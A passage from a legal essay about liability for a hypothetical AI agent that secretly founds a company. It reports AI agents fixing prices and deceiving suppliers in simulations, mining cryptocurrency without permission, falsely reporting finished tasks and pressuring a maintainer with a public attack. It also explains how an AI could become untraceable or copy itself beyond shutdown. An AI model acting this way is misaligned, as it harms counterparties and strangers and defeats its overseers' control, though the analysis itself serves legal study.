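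The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of what AI agents can do for money. It tests them on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, so the losses in Anthropic's shop are a poor guide to what current models could earn.

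However, the index measures the quality of the work. The projects are provided, so the agent doesn't have to find clients, agree a price or persuade anyone to pay.

To support itself, an AI-run company needs revenue at least equal to its computing costs plus its fees. The fees include state charges, payment processing and perhaps the lawyer Bayern would keep on retainer. For a company that does freelance work, the condition is:

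n × (p × v − c) ≥ F

Here n is the number of projects it attempts each month, p is the share that clients accept and pay for, v is the price of a project, c is the computing cost of one attempt, and F is the month's fees. The company pays for computing on every attempt, including the failures.

In a hypothetical example, each project pays $200, each attempt costs $30 in computing, fees are $500 a month, and clients accept work at the rates in the Remote Labor Index.

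| Share of projects accepted | Average income per attempt | Left after computing | Attempts needed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | −$25.00 | Never breaks even |
| 21% | $42.00 | $12.00 | 42 |
| 41.3% | $82.60 | $52.60 | 10 |

With these numbers, the company can cover its fees only if clients accept more than 15% of its work and it finds enough of them. Below that acceptance rate, each extra project adds to its losses on average. The best agent of October 2025 would have been far below 15% and several of today's are above it, but this result depends heavily on the invented prices. For example, running a model at high effort may cost much more than $30 a project.

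A company that covers its costs on average can still lose money in some months. At the 41.3% rate, a company that attempts ten projects a month spends $800 and needs four paying clients to cover it. If each project succeeds or fails independently, the company will get three or fewer in about 35% of months. It therefore needs savings or a lender, and it has to buy computing before its first client pays. Aineko LLC could get that starting money from Conder, but an agent that set out alone would need another source.

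Orphan AI has an easier start because it runs on Parent's computers. As long as Parent pays for them, Orphan, Inc. can keep nearly everything it takes in, so even a business that could not support itself would build up a balance. The company's income has to cover all its costs, including computing, only once Parent notices the expense and stops paying, or once Orphan AI moves to servers the company pays for.

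## How the creator's control is lost, step by step

Parent loses control of Orphan AI in stages, though Fagan treats the loss as a single break. Some of Parent's means of control weaken before the company exists, and others can last long afterwards.

### Five means of control

Parent starts with five:

- It can give Orphan AI instructions.
- It can find out what Orphan AI is doing.
- It can get at the code and the computers, so it can change Orphan AI or switch it off.
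- It can own any company that Orphan AI runs, or claim to.
- It can control the money, both by collecting what Orphan AI earns and by refusing to pay its costs.

Legal control, such as ownership, is a right that a court will enforce. Technical control is access to the code and computers, and it works without a court's help. Financial control is the ability to spend the money. A person can have one kind without the others. For example, someone who owns a crypto wallet but has lost the key has only legal control of the money.

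The table shows Orphan AI at five stages. In the last, a copy of Orphan AI runs on servers outside Parent and contains nothing that links it to Parent. The table is based on Fagan's assumption that nobody at Parent has heard of Orphan, Inc.

| Means of control | Narrow task | Order to "generate profit" | New company | Retained profits | Untraceable copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific | Open-ended | Open-ended | Open-ended | None reach the copy |
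| Information | Good | Partial | Parent doesn't know of the company | Parent doesn't know of the profits | None |
| Code and computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the AI moves to other servers | No |
| Ownership of the company | No company yet | No company yet | A claim Parent doesn't know it has | The same claim | A claim Parent can't prove |
| Money | Parent collects the income and pays the costs | Same | Parent still pays for computing | The company can pay for itself | No |

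Parent loses information about Orphan AI first and access to the code last. For much of the story, Parent could switch Orphan AI off but has no reason to.

### Discretion, information and loyalty

At first, Orphan AI searches one database for one kind of gap. Parent's employees process each invention it suggests, so any bad suggestion reaches an employee.

The order to "generate profit" removes that check. Kolt analyses AI agents using the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when a person delegates work to someone who knows different things and may have different aims. Three of these problems apply to Orphan AI: discretion, unequal information and loyalty.

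Parent has to leave Orphan AI some discretion because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe the cost of trying as impossibly high. Legal agents also work from incomplete instructions, and the Restatement expects them to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and sometimes to ask. An employee told to make a profit would probably ask before going into medical software, but Orphan AI never asks. Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them ask more often.

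The law also requires an agent to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. Parent would have wanted to know about several unfiled inventions. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to software, because researchers are still working out how to establish what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports it accurately. But an AI agent can automatically keep a detailed record of its activities, which few employees do. Parent might have had a log that listed every invention. Somebody would still have had to read it, and AI agents can work too fast for people to keep up. A second AI agent could read the log, but it might have the same faults as the first.

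Loyalty is the most awkward of the three. The Restatement forbids an agent to compete with the principal, or to use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Orphan AI appears to clearly breach this duty by using Parent's unfiled inventions for the benefit of Orphan, Inc., but Parent's order didn't specify whose profit it should generate. Read literally, the order lets Orphan AI comply by making money for Orphan, Inc. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, and thinks the problem is often incompetence. AI agents can also serve the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that one deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request.

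The usual ways of keeping people loyal don't work well on software. Profit shares and fines influence managers because managers care about money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver as saying that if programmers made an AI care about its own resources, they would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to treating software like a human agent at all. They use the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for much of the solution. AI agents deal with other firms through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain requests. A bank's API could refuse a transfer above a set limit, no matter how Orphan AI interprets its instructions.

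This is a good argument about accounts Parent knows about, where Parent can choose the limits. It helps Parent much less with Orphan, Inc.'s account, where the bank can still refuse a payment but Parent has no say.

### What a separate company changes

When Orphan AI creates Orphan, Inc., the new company can own the diagnostic business and sign its contracts, but this doesn't move Orphan AI itself. If it still runs on Parent's servers, Parent's engineers can read its files, rewrite its code or turn it off. Fagan says that once Parent learns of Orphan, Inc.'s output, it can simply take control of the company, as long as it has access to Orphan's code. He calls the possibility that the company might sue Parent for doing so "fanciful". Neither Parent's knowledge of the company nor its access to the code depends on the company's legal form.

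Parent's legal control is weaker. In Fagan's hypothetical, no legal person owns Orphan, Inc., so Parent has no shares to vote and would have to persuade a court that it owns the company. Parent could also sue over the use of its inventions. Fagan cites the patent statute, under which a successful claimant gets at least a reasonable royalty, but nobody has patented these inventions, so Parent would probably have to rely on trade secret law. Parent could not bring either claim unless it knew the company existed.

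Switching Orphan AI off would be quicker than a lawsuit but wouldn't solve everything. The money would stay in Orphan, Inc.'s account until a court or someone with authority over the account told the bank to release it. Hospitals might be relying on the software. Orphan AI also built a new tool to exploit the inventions, and Parent would have to find and stop that tool too. The Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal, and it's hard to read such consent into an order to make money.

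Two comparisons with human businesses show how unusual Parent's position is.

Suppose an employee of Parent had found the inventions, kept quiet about them and sold the software through a private company. The employee would have broken the duties of loyalty and disclosure, and Parent could dismiss the employee and sue for the profits. The threat of a lawsuit might have prevented the scheme, because the employee has savings and a reputation to lose. But Parent can't search the employee's memory or stop the employee from thinking about patents. Parent can inspect, copy or delete Orphan AI, but there is no person to sue or deter. If Orphan AI moves to servers that Parent can't enter, Parent loses this technical control and still lacks the legal remedies it would have against an employee.

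If Parent itself had set up Orphan, Inc. as a subsidiary, put Orphan AI in charge and stopped reading the reports, its control would have lapsed through neglect. Parent could take charge again whenever it chose, because it would still have the shares, the passwords and the contract with the hosting firm. Courts would also have familiar ways of holding it responsible. Fagan mentions veil piercing, in which a court makes a company's owners pay its debts, and successor liability, which can make one company answer for the acts of another connected with it. Both depend on some remaining connection between the creator and the company.

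Fagan expects directors to supervise less as software improves. He thinks that once an AI is better than the human specialists who would check it, directors might fulfil their duties by doing little more than making sure it is up to date. Nobody checks a pocket calculator's answers by hand, and the comparison is reasonable for software that calculates tax bills, which is his example. It is much weaker for an AI that can open accounts and found companies, because accurate work doesn't guarantee that the AI will stay within its job.

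The AI-run companies that firms such as Meow now sell are more like the subsidiary, because each has a human owner who proved their identity at the start. Orphan, Inc., which Parent never knew about, is more like the employee.

### Why keeping the profits matters

While Orphan, Inc. has no money of its own, it depends on Parent to pay for its computing. This gives Parent some control over the company even if Parent knows nothing about it. Parent's finance department could shut the company down by accident if it cut the budget for patent research. Once the company keeps its profits and can buy its own computing, a budget cut would no longer shut it down.

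It doesn't follow that nobody can stop it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

1. A human sponsor supplies the AI agent's accounts, computing and money, and can end it by stopping the process.
2. The AI agent earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or account.
3. It can set up copies of itself on new hosts, so it no longer depends on any one machine.
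4. It can also change its own code and strategy when conditions change.

Once it has its profits, Orphan AI could be at the second level. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", but add that researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic. Money alone wouldn't make Orphan AI unstoppable, because shutting down its host would still stop it.

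Parent's control therefore depends on how Orphan AI spends the money. If it rents servers in Orphan, Inc.'s name, Parent can't switch it off directly and would have to ask the hosting firm to cut off a paying customer. The firm might reasonably want to see a court order first.

The creator loses further control if an AI agent creates its wallet key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that keeps data secret even from the people who deployed the software. The deployer then has no way to extract the key (Hu and Fangting, 2026). *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the paper that describes this, gives the example of Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where AI agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to raise money and produce successor agents. Whoever controls the computer's power supply can still turn off the copy of the agent running on it, but the money may be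 lost for good if the key exists nowhere else. Qu and colleagues add that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically novelty cryptocurrencies, which leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules.

Copying is a more serious threat to technical control because it makes any single machine dispensable. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies can persist if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

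where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down.

The condition makes survival possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that each running copy starts a new one twice a month on average, that others shut it down at an average rate of once a month, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the rest. The number of copies will tend to grow. But if only one copy is running at the start, there is still a 1/2 chance that they all die out, because the first few may be shut down before they can multiply. If five copies are already running, the chance is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Parent's chance of stopping them therefore depends heavily on how early it acts. Copies also cost money, and Orphan, Inc.'s retained profits could pay for the first few.

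### How an AI becomes untraceable

An AI is traceable if evidence links it to an identifiable creator or owner. Fagan gives three ways in which that link can disappear:

1. The owner loses an AI that contains nothing to identify the owner, much as someone might lose a pet with no tag.
2. An AI creates another AI that contains nothing to connect it with the first.
3. The owner deliberately builds an untraceable AI, perhaps with an anonymous cryptocurrency address so that it can pay its own way.

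The first two can happen without bad intentions. Fagan notes that automated uploads, deployment scripts and backup services can all carry code from a private server to a cloud. The code's location is also evidence of where it came from. An unlabelled AI found on a server that only one firm can enter probably came from that firm, but location is very weak evidence on a public cloud, where thousands of customers run software.

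Once a copy is untraceable, Parent loses whatever control it had left. It can't switch off software it can't find, or prove that it owns the copy's earnings. The patient with the missed tumour also can't show that Parent had anything to do with the software.

A business like Orphan, Inc. would find it hard to stay untraceable, though, because hospitals would pay into a bank account, which should lead to a named person. To avoid this, the copy would have to give up most of its dollar income or use someone else's name, in which case an investigator might find a hired nominee who had never heard of Parent. Complete untraceability is therefore unlikely for a supplier of medical software, and more likely for a business that sells online services for cryptocurrency.

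The principal can also disappear while the records survive. Hu and Fangting imagine AI agents whose owners have died, lost their keys or belonged to an online organisation that members gradually abandoned. The agents keep trading because nothing on the blockchain records that their principals have gone. The paper shows that a court could know exactly who owned an AI agent and still find nobody able to stop it. However, it is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

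Kolt's analysis is less useful here because it depends on there being a principal, and an untraceable copy has none in practice. The copy has nobody to keep informed or be loyal to, no instructions to interpret, and nobody to monitor or dismiss it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and argues that principal-agent models "collapse entirely" when no identifiable human sponsor exists. That seems right about the untraceable copy, but most of what went wrong with Orphan AI happened while it still had a principal, and Kolt's analysis explains that part well.

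*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent would lose its authority when it lost its principal. Each agent would carry a credential that expires, and services in the system would refuse to deal with any agent whose credential had run out. An agent with unclear ownership could not register. An AI agent now usually carries on until someone stops it, and this system would reverse that. It would work only with services that check credentials, so an agent could keep going by trading with those that don't.

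### Breaks that the creator arranges

A creator who deliberately builds an untraceable AI may still control it and be hiding that control. Fagan describes how a firm could secretly program a seemingly ownerless AI to work for it. If the AI caused an accident, it would look like an independent contractor, and a firm is less likely to be responsible for a contractor's accidents than for its own. The AI could also collect payments and secretly pass them to the firm, which would pay no tax on them.

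If Orphan AI escapes by accident, Parent no longer controls it, but an investigator may still be able to trace it through its code, old invoices or its searches of the patent database. A firm that fakes a break keeps control and leaves investigators much less to find. A court that looked only at traceability could therefore hold the careless firm responsible and miss the dishonest one.

The money may give the dishonest firm away. Qu and colleagues set out three arrangements for an AI agent that copies itself:

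- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns.
- All the copies share one wallet with the developer, who can hold them back by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has a private wallet for its costs and sends part of any surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

Both kinds of shared wallet benefit the developer, so Qu and colleagues expect them to appear first. These wallets also leave payments that investigators may be able to trace. If the copies keep everything, there are no such payments, but a developer who wants a profit has little reason to choose that arrangement. It would suit someone who releases an AI agent as an experiment and intends to give up control. The loss of control is then real, but the developer chose it while still able to choose otherwise.

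A creator can also avoid control without hiding anything, by not monitoring the AI. Gabison and Xian note that courts consider how much control the hirer exercised when they decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that applying such a rule to AI would reward operators for failing to control their programs. Parent could give a vague order, leave the logs unread and accept any profits. An outsider might not be able to tell this from an honest mistake. Evidence of who paid for the servers, who received the money and who ignored or switched off the alerts would help, but much of it would be in Parent's own files.

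## Whether the creator could have foreseen the harm

Suppose Parent made an honest mistake and had no idea that Orphan AI had founded a company. The patient whose tumour the software missed could still sue Parent for negligence, but she would have to show that a reasonable firm in its position would have foreseen this kind of harm. Fagan writes that the break in Parent's control "may not be foreseeable". That is not a complete defence, because courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and people can foresee a harm without foreseeing how it will come about.

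### How courts use foreseeability

Foreseeability limits whom a defendant must take care to protect, and it limits which consequences a careless defendant has to pay for.

The best-known American case on whom a defendant must protect is Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away on the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the package had suggested danger to a person standing where she was.

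The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which covers civil wrongs, limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". One of its examples is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If she drops the gun and breaks her toe, the hunter isn't liable, because the only risk that made his act careless was that somebody might get shot.

Whether harm was foreseeable depends much more on the type of harm than on the exact course of events. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the workmen's employer liable because burns are an obvious danger of leaving paraffin lamps near children, even though nobody could have expected an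 explosion.

A year later, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing. A cover fell into a vat of molten cyanide, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. Both victims were burned by something hot, so the different results are hard to explain except by how broadly the judges described what happened.

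### Two descriptions of what Orphan AI did

Orphan, Inc. raises the same difficulty. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a patent-search tool would found a medical diagnostics company, but it is much easier to predict that an AI agent told to make money will use means its creator never intended.

The Restatement's test helps somewhat in choosing between these descriptions because it starts with what the defendant did wrong. If Parent was careless, it was probably in giving the AI agent an open-ended order to make money and then not watching what happened. The danger in doing that is that the agent might go into a business nobody had approved and harm a stranger. On this view, the new company is a detail of how the harm came about, like the explosion in Edinburgh. Parent could then lose even if Fagan is right that the break in control was unforeseeable.

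Parent has a better argument about the type of injury. A careful firm might expect a patent tool with a profit target to infringe someone's patent or mislead a customer. Those wrongs cause financial loss, whereas a missed tumour may kill the patient. Parent would therefore compare the patient to the child with the broken toe.

The patient can reply that at least some of the inventions Orphan AI found must have had medical uses, because the diagnostic software depended entirely on them. If Parent pointed the tool at patents for scanners and blood tests, it can't be very surprised that the resulting product was medical. Parent's argument looks much stronger if the patents were for phone chargers. Fagan doesn't specify which patents Orphan AI searched, which could decide the case.

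A description can also be too broad. "Something might go wrong" is true of every activity, and a court that accepted it would make creators liable for every harm. The description has to be general enough to leave out accidental details, but specific enough that Parent could have known what to guard against. American judges usually leave such questions to a jury unless only one answer is reasonable, so two patients with identical injuries might get different results.

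Scholars had been describing AI-run companies since 2014, but that doesn't help the patient much. Lawyers can imagine nearly any danger, but a danger counts as foreseeable only if it is likely enough that a reasonable person would take it into account. How likely it must be depends partly on what precautions would cost.

### Whether an AI agent's act can break the chain of causation

Losing control of something doesn't end a person's responsibility for it, although Fagan's "break in the chain of Parent's control" resembles a phrase from the law of causation. A driver who parks a lorry on a hill without setting the handbrake loses control when it rolls, and is still liable for whatever it hits. But a careless person may escape liability if someone else's later, independent act is so far outside the original danger that a court treats it as the real cause, called a superseding cause.

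Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting (1980) shows how hard it is for a defendant to establish that a harm was unforeseeable. A contractor failed to fence off a roadworks site properly. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into the site and hit a worker, who was burned by boiling enamel. New York's highest court held that the jury could still blame the contractor, because a car entering the site was the danger a proper barrier should have guarded against.

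It is doubtful that anything Orphan AI does can count as an independent act. If it is only Parent's instrument, there is no second person to blame. Even if it is more than that, California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI, although they can still present evidence about foreseeability. The argument for independence is that Orphan AI chose a plan no human wrote, which most instruments don't do. Kolt expects the firms behind AI agents to point to the agents' autonomy for this reason.

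Even if a court treated founding the company as an independent act, that label would probably change little. The court would still ask whether the act was among the dangers that made Parent's conduct careless, so both sides would again argue about how to describe it.

Acts by humans could matter more. A doctor's reliance on the software doesn't break the chain of causation, because the software was made for doctors. Parent would have a better argument if an outsider had tricked Orphan AI into founding the company, unless Parent should have expected outsiders to try.

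Orphan AI also built another tool to exploit the inventions, which adds a step to the chain of causation. Gabison and Xian would treat the choice of the original AI agent as a matter of negligent selection, meaning the creator failed to check the agent properly before using it. When that agent picks others to do part of the work, they think the creator's fault is more likely to be negligent supervision. In either case, the patient's complaint concerns what Parent's employees did or failed to do, which is easier to prove than what happened inside Orphan AI.

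### Does the requirement suit software that nobody can predict?

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising a legal agent, but only if there was a foreseeable likelihood of harm. Kolt accepts that there are generally good moral and economic reasons for this limit, but doubts that it suits AI agents, because their behaviour is highly unpredictable and outsiders can see little of how they work.

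The economic reason is that the threat of damages makes people more careful only about dangers they can anticipate. If Parent could not have predicted Orphan, Inc., that threat would not have changed how Parent wrote the order, though it might have changed whether Parent gave the order at all.

Courts ask what a reasonable creator would have known, including what ordinary tests would have revealed, so Parent gains nothing by skipping tests that its competitors run. This weakens the argument for dropping the requirement that harm be foreseeable. Under that argument, a creator that understands its AI agent poorly can foresee less of what the agent will do and might therefore pay less, while a creator that tests thoroughly produces records that a victim's lawyer can use against it. The argument does hold when the whole industry is ignorant of a risk, because creators then escape liability and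 victims bear the losses.

When several firms are involved, each may plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Gabison and Xian point out that companies providing AI can't anticipate how their customers will use it, while customers can't easily judge whether it is defective. If Parent rented its model, the developer could say that it had never heard of the patent project, and Parent could say that it had never seen the model behave badly. Kolt proposes asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. He would count access to safety test results as part of the ability to prevent harm.

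The developer often knows more than a customer about what an AI agent might do, because it can learn from every customer's deployments. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one deployment in 1,000, and that deployments are independent. A firm with a single deployment has a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. A developer whose customers run 10,000 deployments should expect about ten cases and has a 99.995% chance of at least one, but these cases help it foresee the harm only if it finds out about them.

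A few successful tests also wouldn't settle whether Parent could have foreseen the harm. Gabison and Xian note that an AI agent's behaviour can vary between trials even with the same instructions. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of trials has about a 90% chance of passing ten in a row.

### Tests in which AI agents had to make money

The best evidence on orders like "generate profit" comes from the testing firm Andon Labs. In February 2025, its paper *Vending-Bench* tested AI agents on running a simulated vending machine business. Each task was simple, but the agents often got worse over long periods. The paper also warned that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have "dual-use potential", meaning that people can use them for harm as well as good. A creator who read it at the time would have worried mainly that an agent would run a business badly.

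Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version, has an AI agent run the business for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The instructions are very close to Parent's order. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used a real shop, also told its model that its task was to "generate profits".

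By 2026 the AI agents were much more competent, and some of them were dishonest.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Conduct in simulated businesses |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed prices with rivals and steered them to expensive suppliers |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate simulation |
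| August | Claude Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Didn't fix prices, but all three deceived suppliers |

In the February results, a price agreement raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup and months later in the simulation denied having misdirected them.

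A newer model isn't necessarily more honest than the one before it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published on 28 May, reported that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of the bad conduct of three earlier Claude models, including lying about refunds. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model, Fable 5, had returned to deceptive negotiation and had planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A creator that tested its AI agent in May and upgraded the model in June could not have relied on the May results.

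Cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs, which is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even at 43%, price-fixing would be far too common for a creator to call it a surprise.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 flagged that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed setting minimum prices and splitting up the products anyway. This matters because a creator might hope that a model trained on the law will follow it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

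Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the September tests, the most recent in this series. Each model ran the business alone six times, starting with $500, and the three then competed in four games. None of them appeared trustworthy. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent the same shipment twice. GPT-6 Sol made the most money, with an average final balance of $14,428.

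All of this happened in simulations, and a model may behave differently when the money is real. The simulations also score AI agents only on money, while a real employer can give them other instructions. But Parent's order to Orphan AI was also only about money, so the simulations are fairly close to Parent's case.

Financial trouble may increase the risk of harm. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents running small businesses in a simulated economy, where they often went bankrupt. Across 58 runs, it examined which tools the agents turned to as losses mounted, and found that pressure to recover money could change their choices. Many of the available options were harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The team repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Because the experimenters supplied the harmful options, the results show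 more about what AI agents do with such options than about whether they would seek them out. Orphan, Inc. was profitable from the start, so this research is more relevant to creators whose AI agents are losing money.

### The AI agent that mined cryptocurrency

An incident during training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is closer to Fagan's story because it really happened and nobody had asked the AI agent to make money. *Let It Flow*, published in December 2025 by a team affiliated with the company, describes training a model called ROME to do software tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

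Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious activity from servers where a team was training an AI agent. Some of the activity was typical of cryptocurrency mining, which means doing heavy computation for a digital currency's network in return for new coins. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in the model's logs when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost.

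The AI agent was not told to mine and did not need to mine to complete its tasks. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which implies that mining was useful to the AI agent for some further purpose. The logs show that the AI agent started the mining and when it happened, but they are weaker evidence of its purpose. The paper also doesn't report the number of incidents, so readers can't calculate a rate from it.

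Even so, this case weakens a creator's claim of surprise more than any of the simulations do. Orphan AI used Parent's inventions and computers for a business nobody had requested, and ROME used its creator's computers in a rather similar way without a profit target. A creator who now gives an AI agent computing power and tells it to make money should expect that it may use that power in ways nobody approved. The ROME incident happened in training, when models try many strange things, so it is a better guide to what a developer should expect than to how a finished product behaves.

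The press also covered the incident. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a Forbes article on it dated 11 March 2026. After that, a business deploying AI agents would find it harder to say that only specialists knew about it.

### AI agents that waited to be told

*Agents of Chaos* is Parent's best evidence, although much of the study supports the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a chat server, and could edit its operating instructions. All six used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to such tools.

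The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. AI agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and used computing resources without limit. In several cases, an AI agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. A creator therefore can't assume that an AI agent's own reports are true. Parent would also struggle to argue that an outsider's interference was unforeseeable, since obeying outsiders was one of the main failures.

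But the AI agents hardly ever started anything themselves. They could have pursued a long project step by step, because OpenClaw prompted them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing and let them schedule their own work. Instead they kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and even an agent with orders to act autonomously did this. Faulty scheduling software explains some of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers had updated the software. One agent had to be told to continue setting up its email, which is far less independence than an agent would need to found a medical company in secret.

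The study was designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are. Its results about initiative are the most likely to go out of date, since they describe two models from early 2026.

At least one other OpenClaw agent showed more initiative. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer who maintains it rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to press him into reversing the decision. The volunteer had no connection to whoever had set up the agent. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an AI agent can respond to an obstacle by harming a stranger.

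### What Parent should have expected, and when

Courts judge a defendant by what a reasonable person would have known at the time, so the date of Parent's order matters. In early 2025, Parent could have argued fairly convincingly that AI agents mostly failed by losing track of what they were doing. By the end of March 2026, the mining incident, the vending machine cartel and *Agents of Chaos* were all public. By then, a reasonable creator should have expected an AI agent with a profit target to use resources without permission, mislead people it dealt with, or misreport its work. The results from June to September make it difficult to treat deception as a fault of one model or developer.

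It is no longer unusual for AI agents to set up businesses either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and compete to make the most real-world profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November, each with $1,000 and a US bank account. All 15 lost money. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. The test shows that current AI agents can get a business running quickly when somebody provides the accounts and asks them to. It also suggests that Orphan, Inc.'s "substantial profits" would have been harder to foresee than its formation.

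None of these studies or incidents involves an AI agent that founded a company against its creator's wishes. In Andon Labs' test, starting a business was the assignment, and ClawBank was pleased with the result in Manfred's case. Fagan's phrase "may not be foreseeable" therefore still fits the founding of Orphan, Inc. But a court is more likely to describe the event as an AI agent making money by means its creator didn't approve, and the phrase no longer fits that description.

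The evidence still helps some victims more than others. It mostly concerns cheated suppliers, customers who never got refunds and owners whose computers did unauthorised work. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so a cheated supplier would usually need another claim, such as breach of contract. The patient has the kind of injury that negligence law typically covers, but no published test has shown an AI agent with a profit target causing such an injury. Her lawyer would have to rely on the medical patents and on the argument that a business willing to deceive its suppliers might also sell a diagnostic product without checking that it works.

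## Whether the creator could have prevented the harm

Even if Parent should have expected Orphan AI to go into a business nobody had approved, the patient still has to show that Parent failed to take a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken. Fagan doubts that there was one. He writes that the break in control may not be "avoidable with responsible programming".

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for a barge that sank in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. The barge had broken loose from its pier, and a tanker's propeller had made a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

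Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10, so the formula requires a precaution that costs $5 and removes the danger. B includes inconvenience as well as money. Hand remarked that the barge must not be the attendant's "prison", since he has to go ashore at times. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

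The attendant probably couldn't have stopped the barge from breaking loose, but he could have called the tugs before it sank. Similarly, Parent's failure to take a precaution could count against it if the precaution would have revealed Orphan AI's company before the software reached the patient, even if it would not have stopped Orphan AI from founding the company.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Orphan AI performs 200,000 acts a year, such as searches, emails and form submissions, and that it costs Parent $1 to have a person review each one. Without precautions, Orphan AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious injury, with a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000,000, or $100,000 a year.

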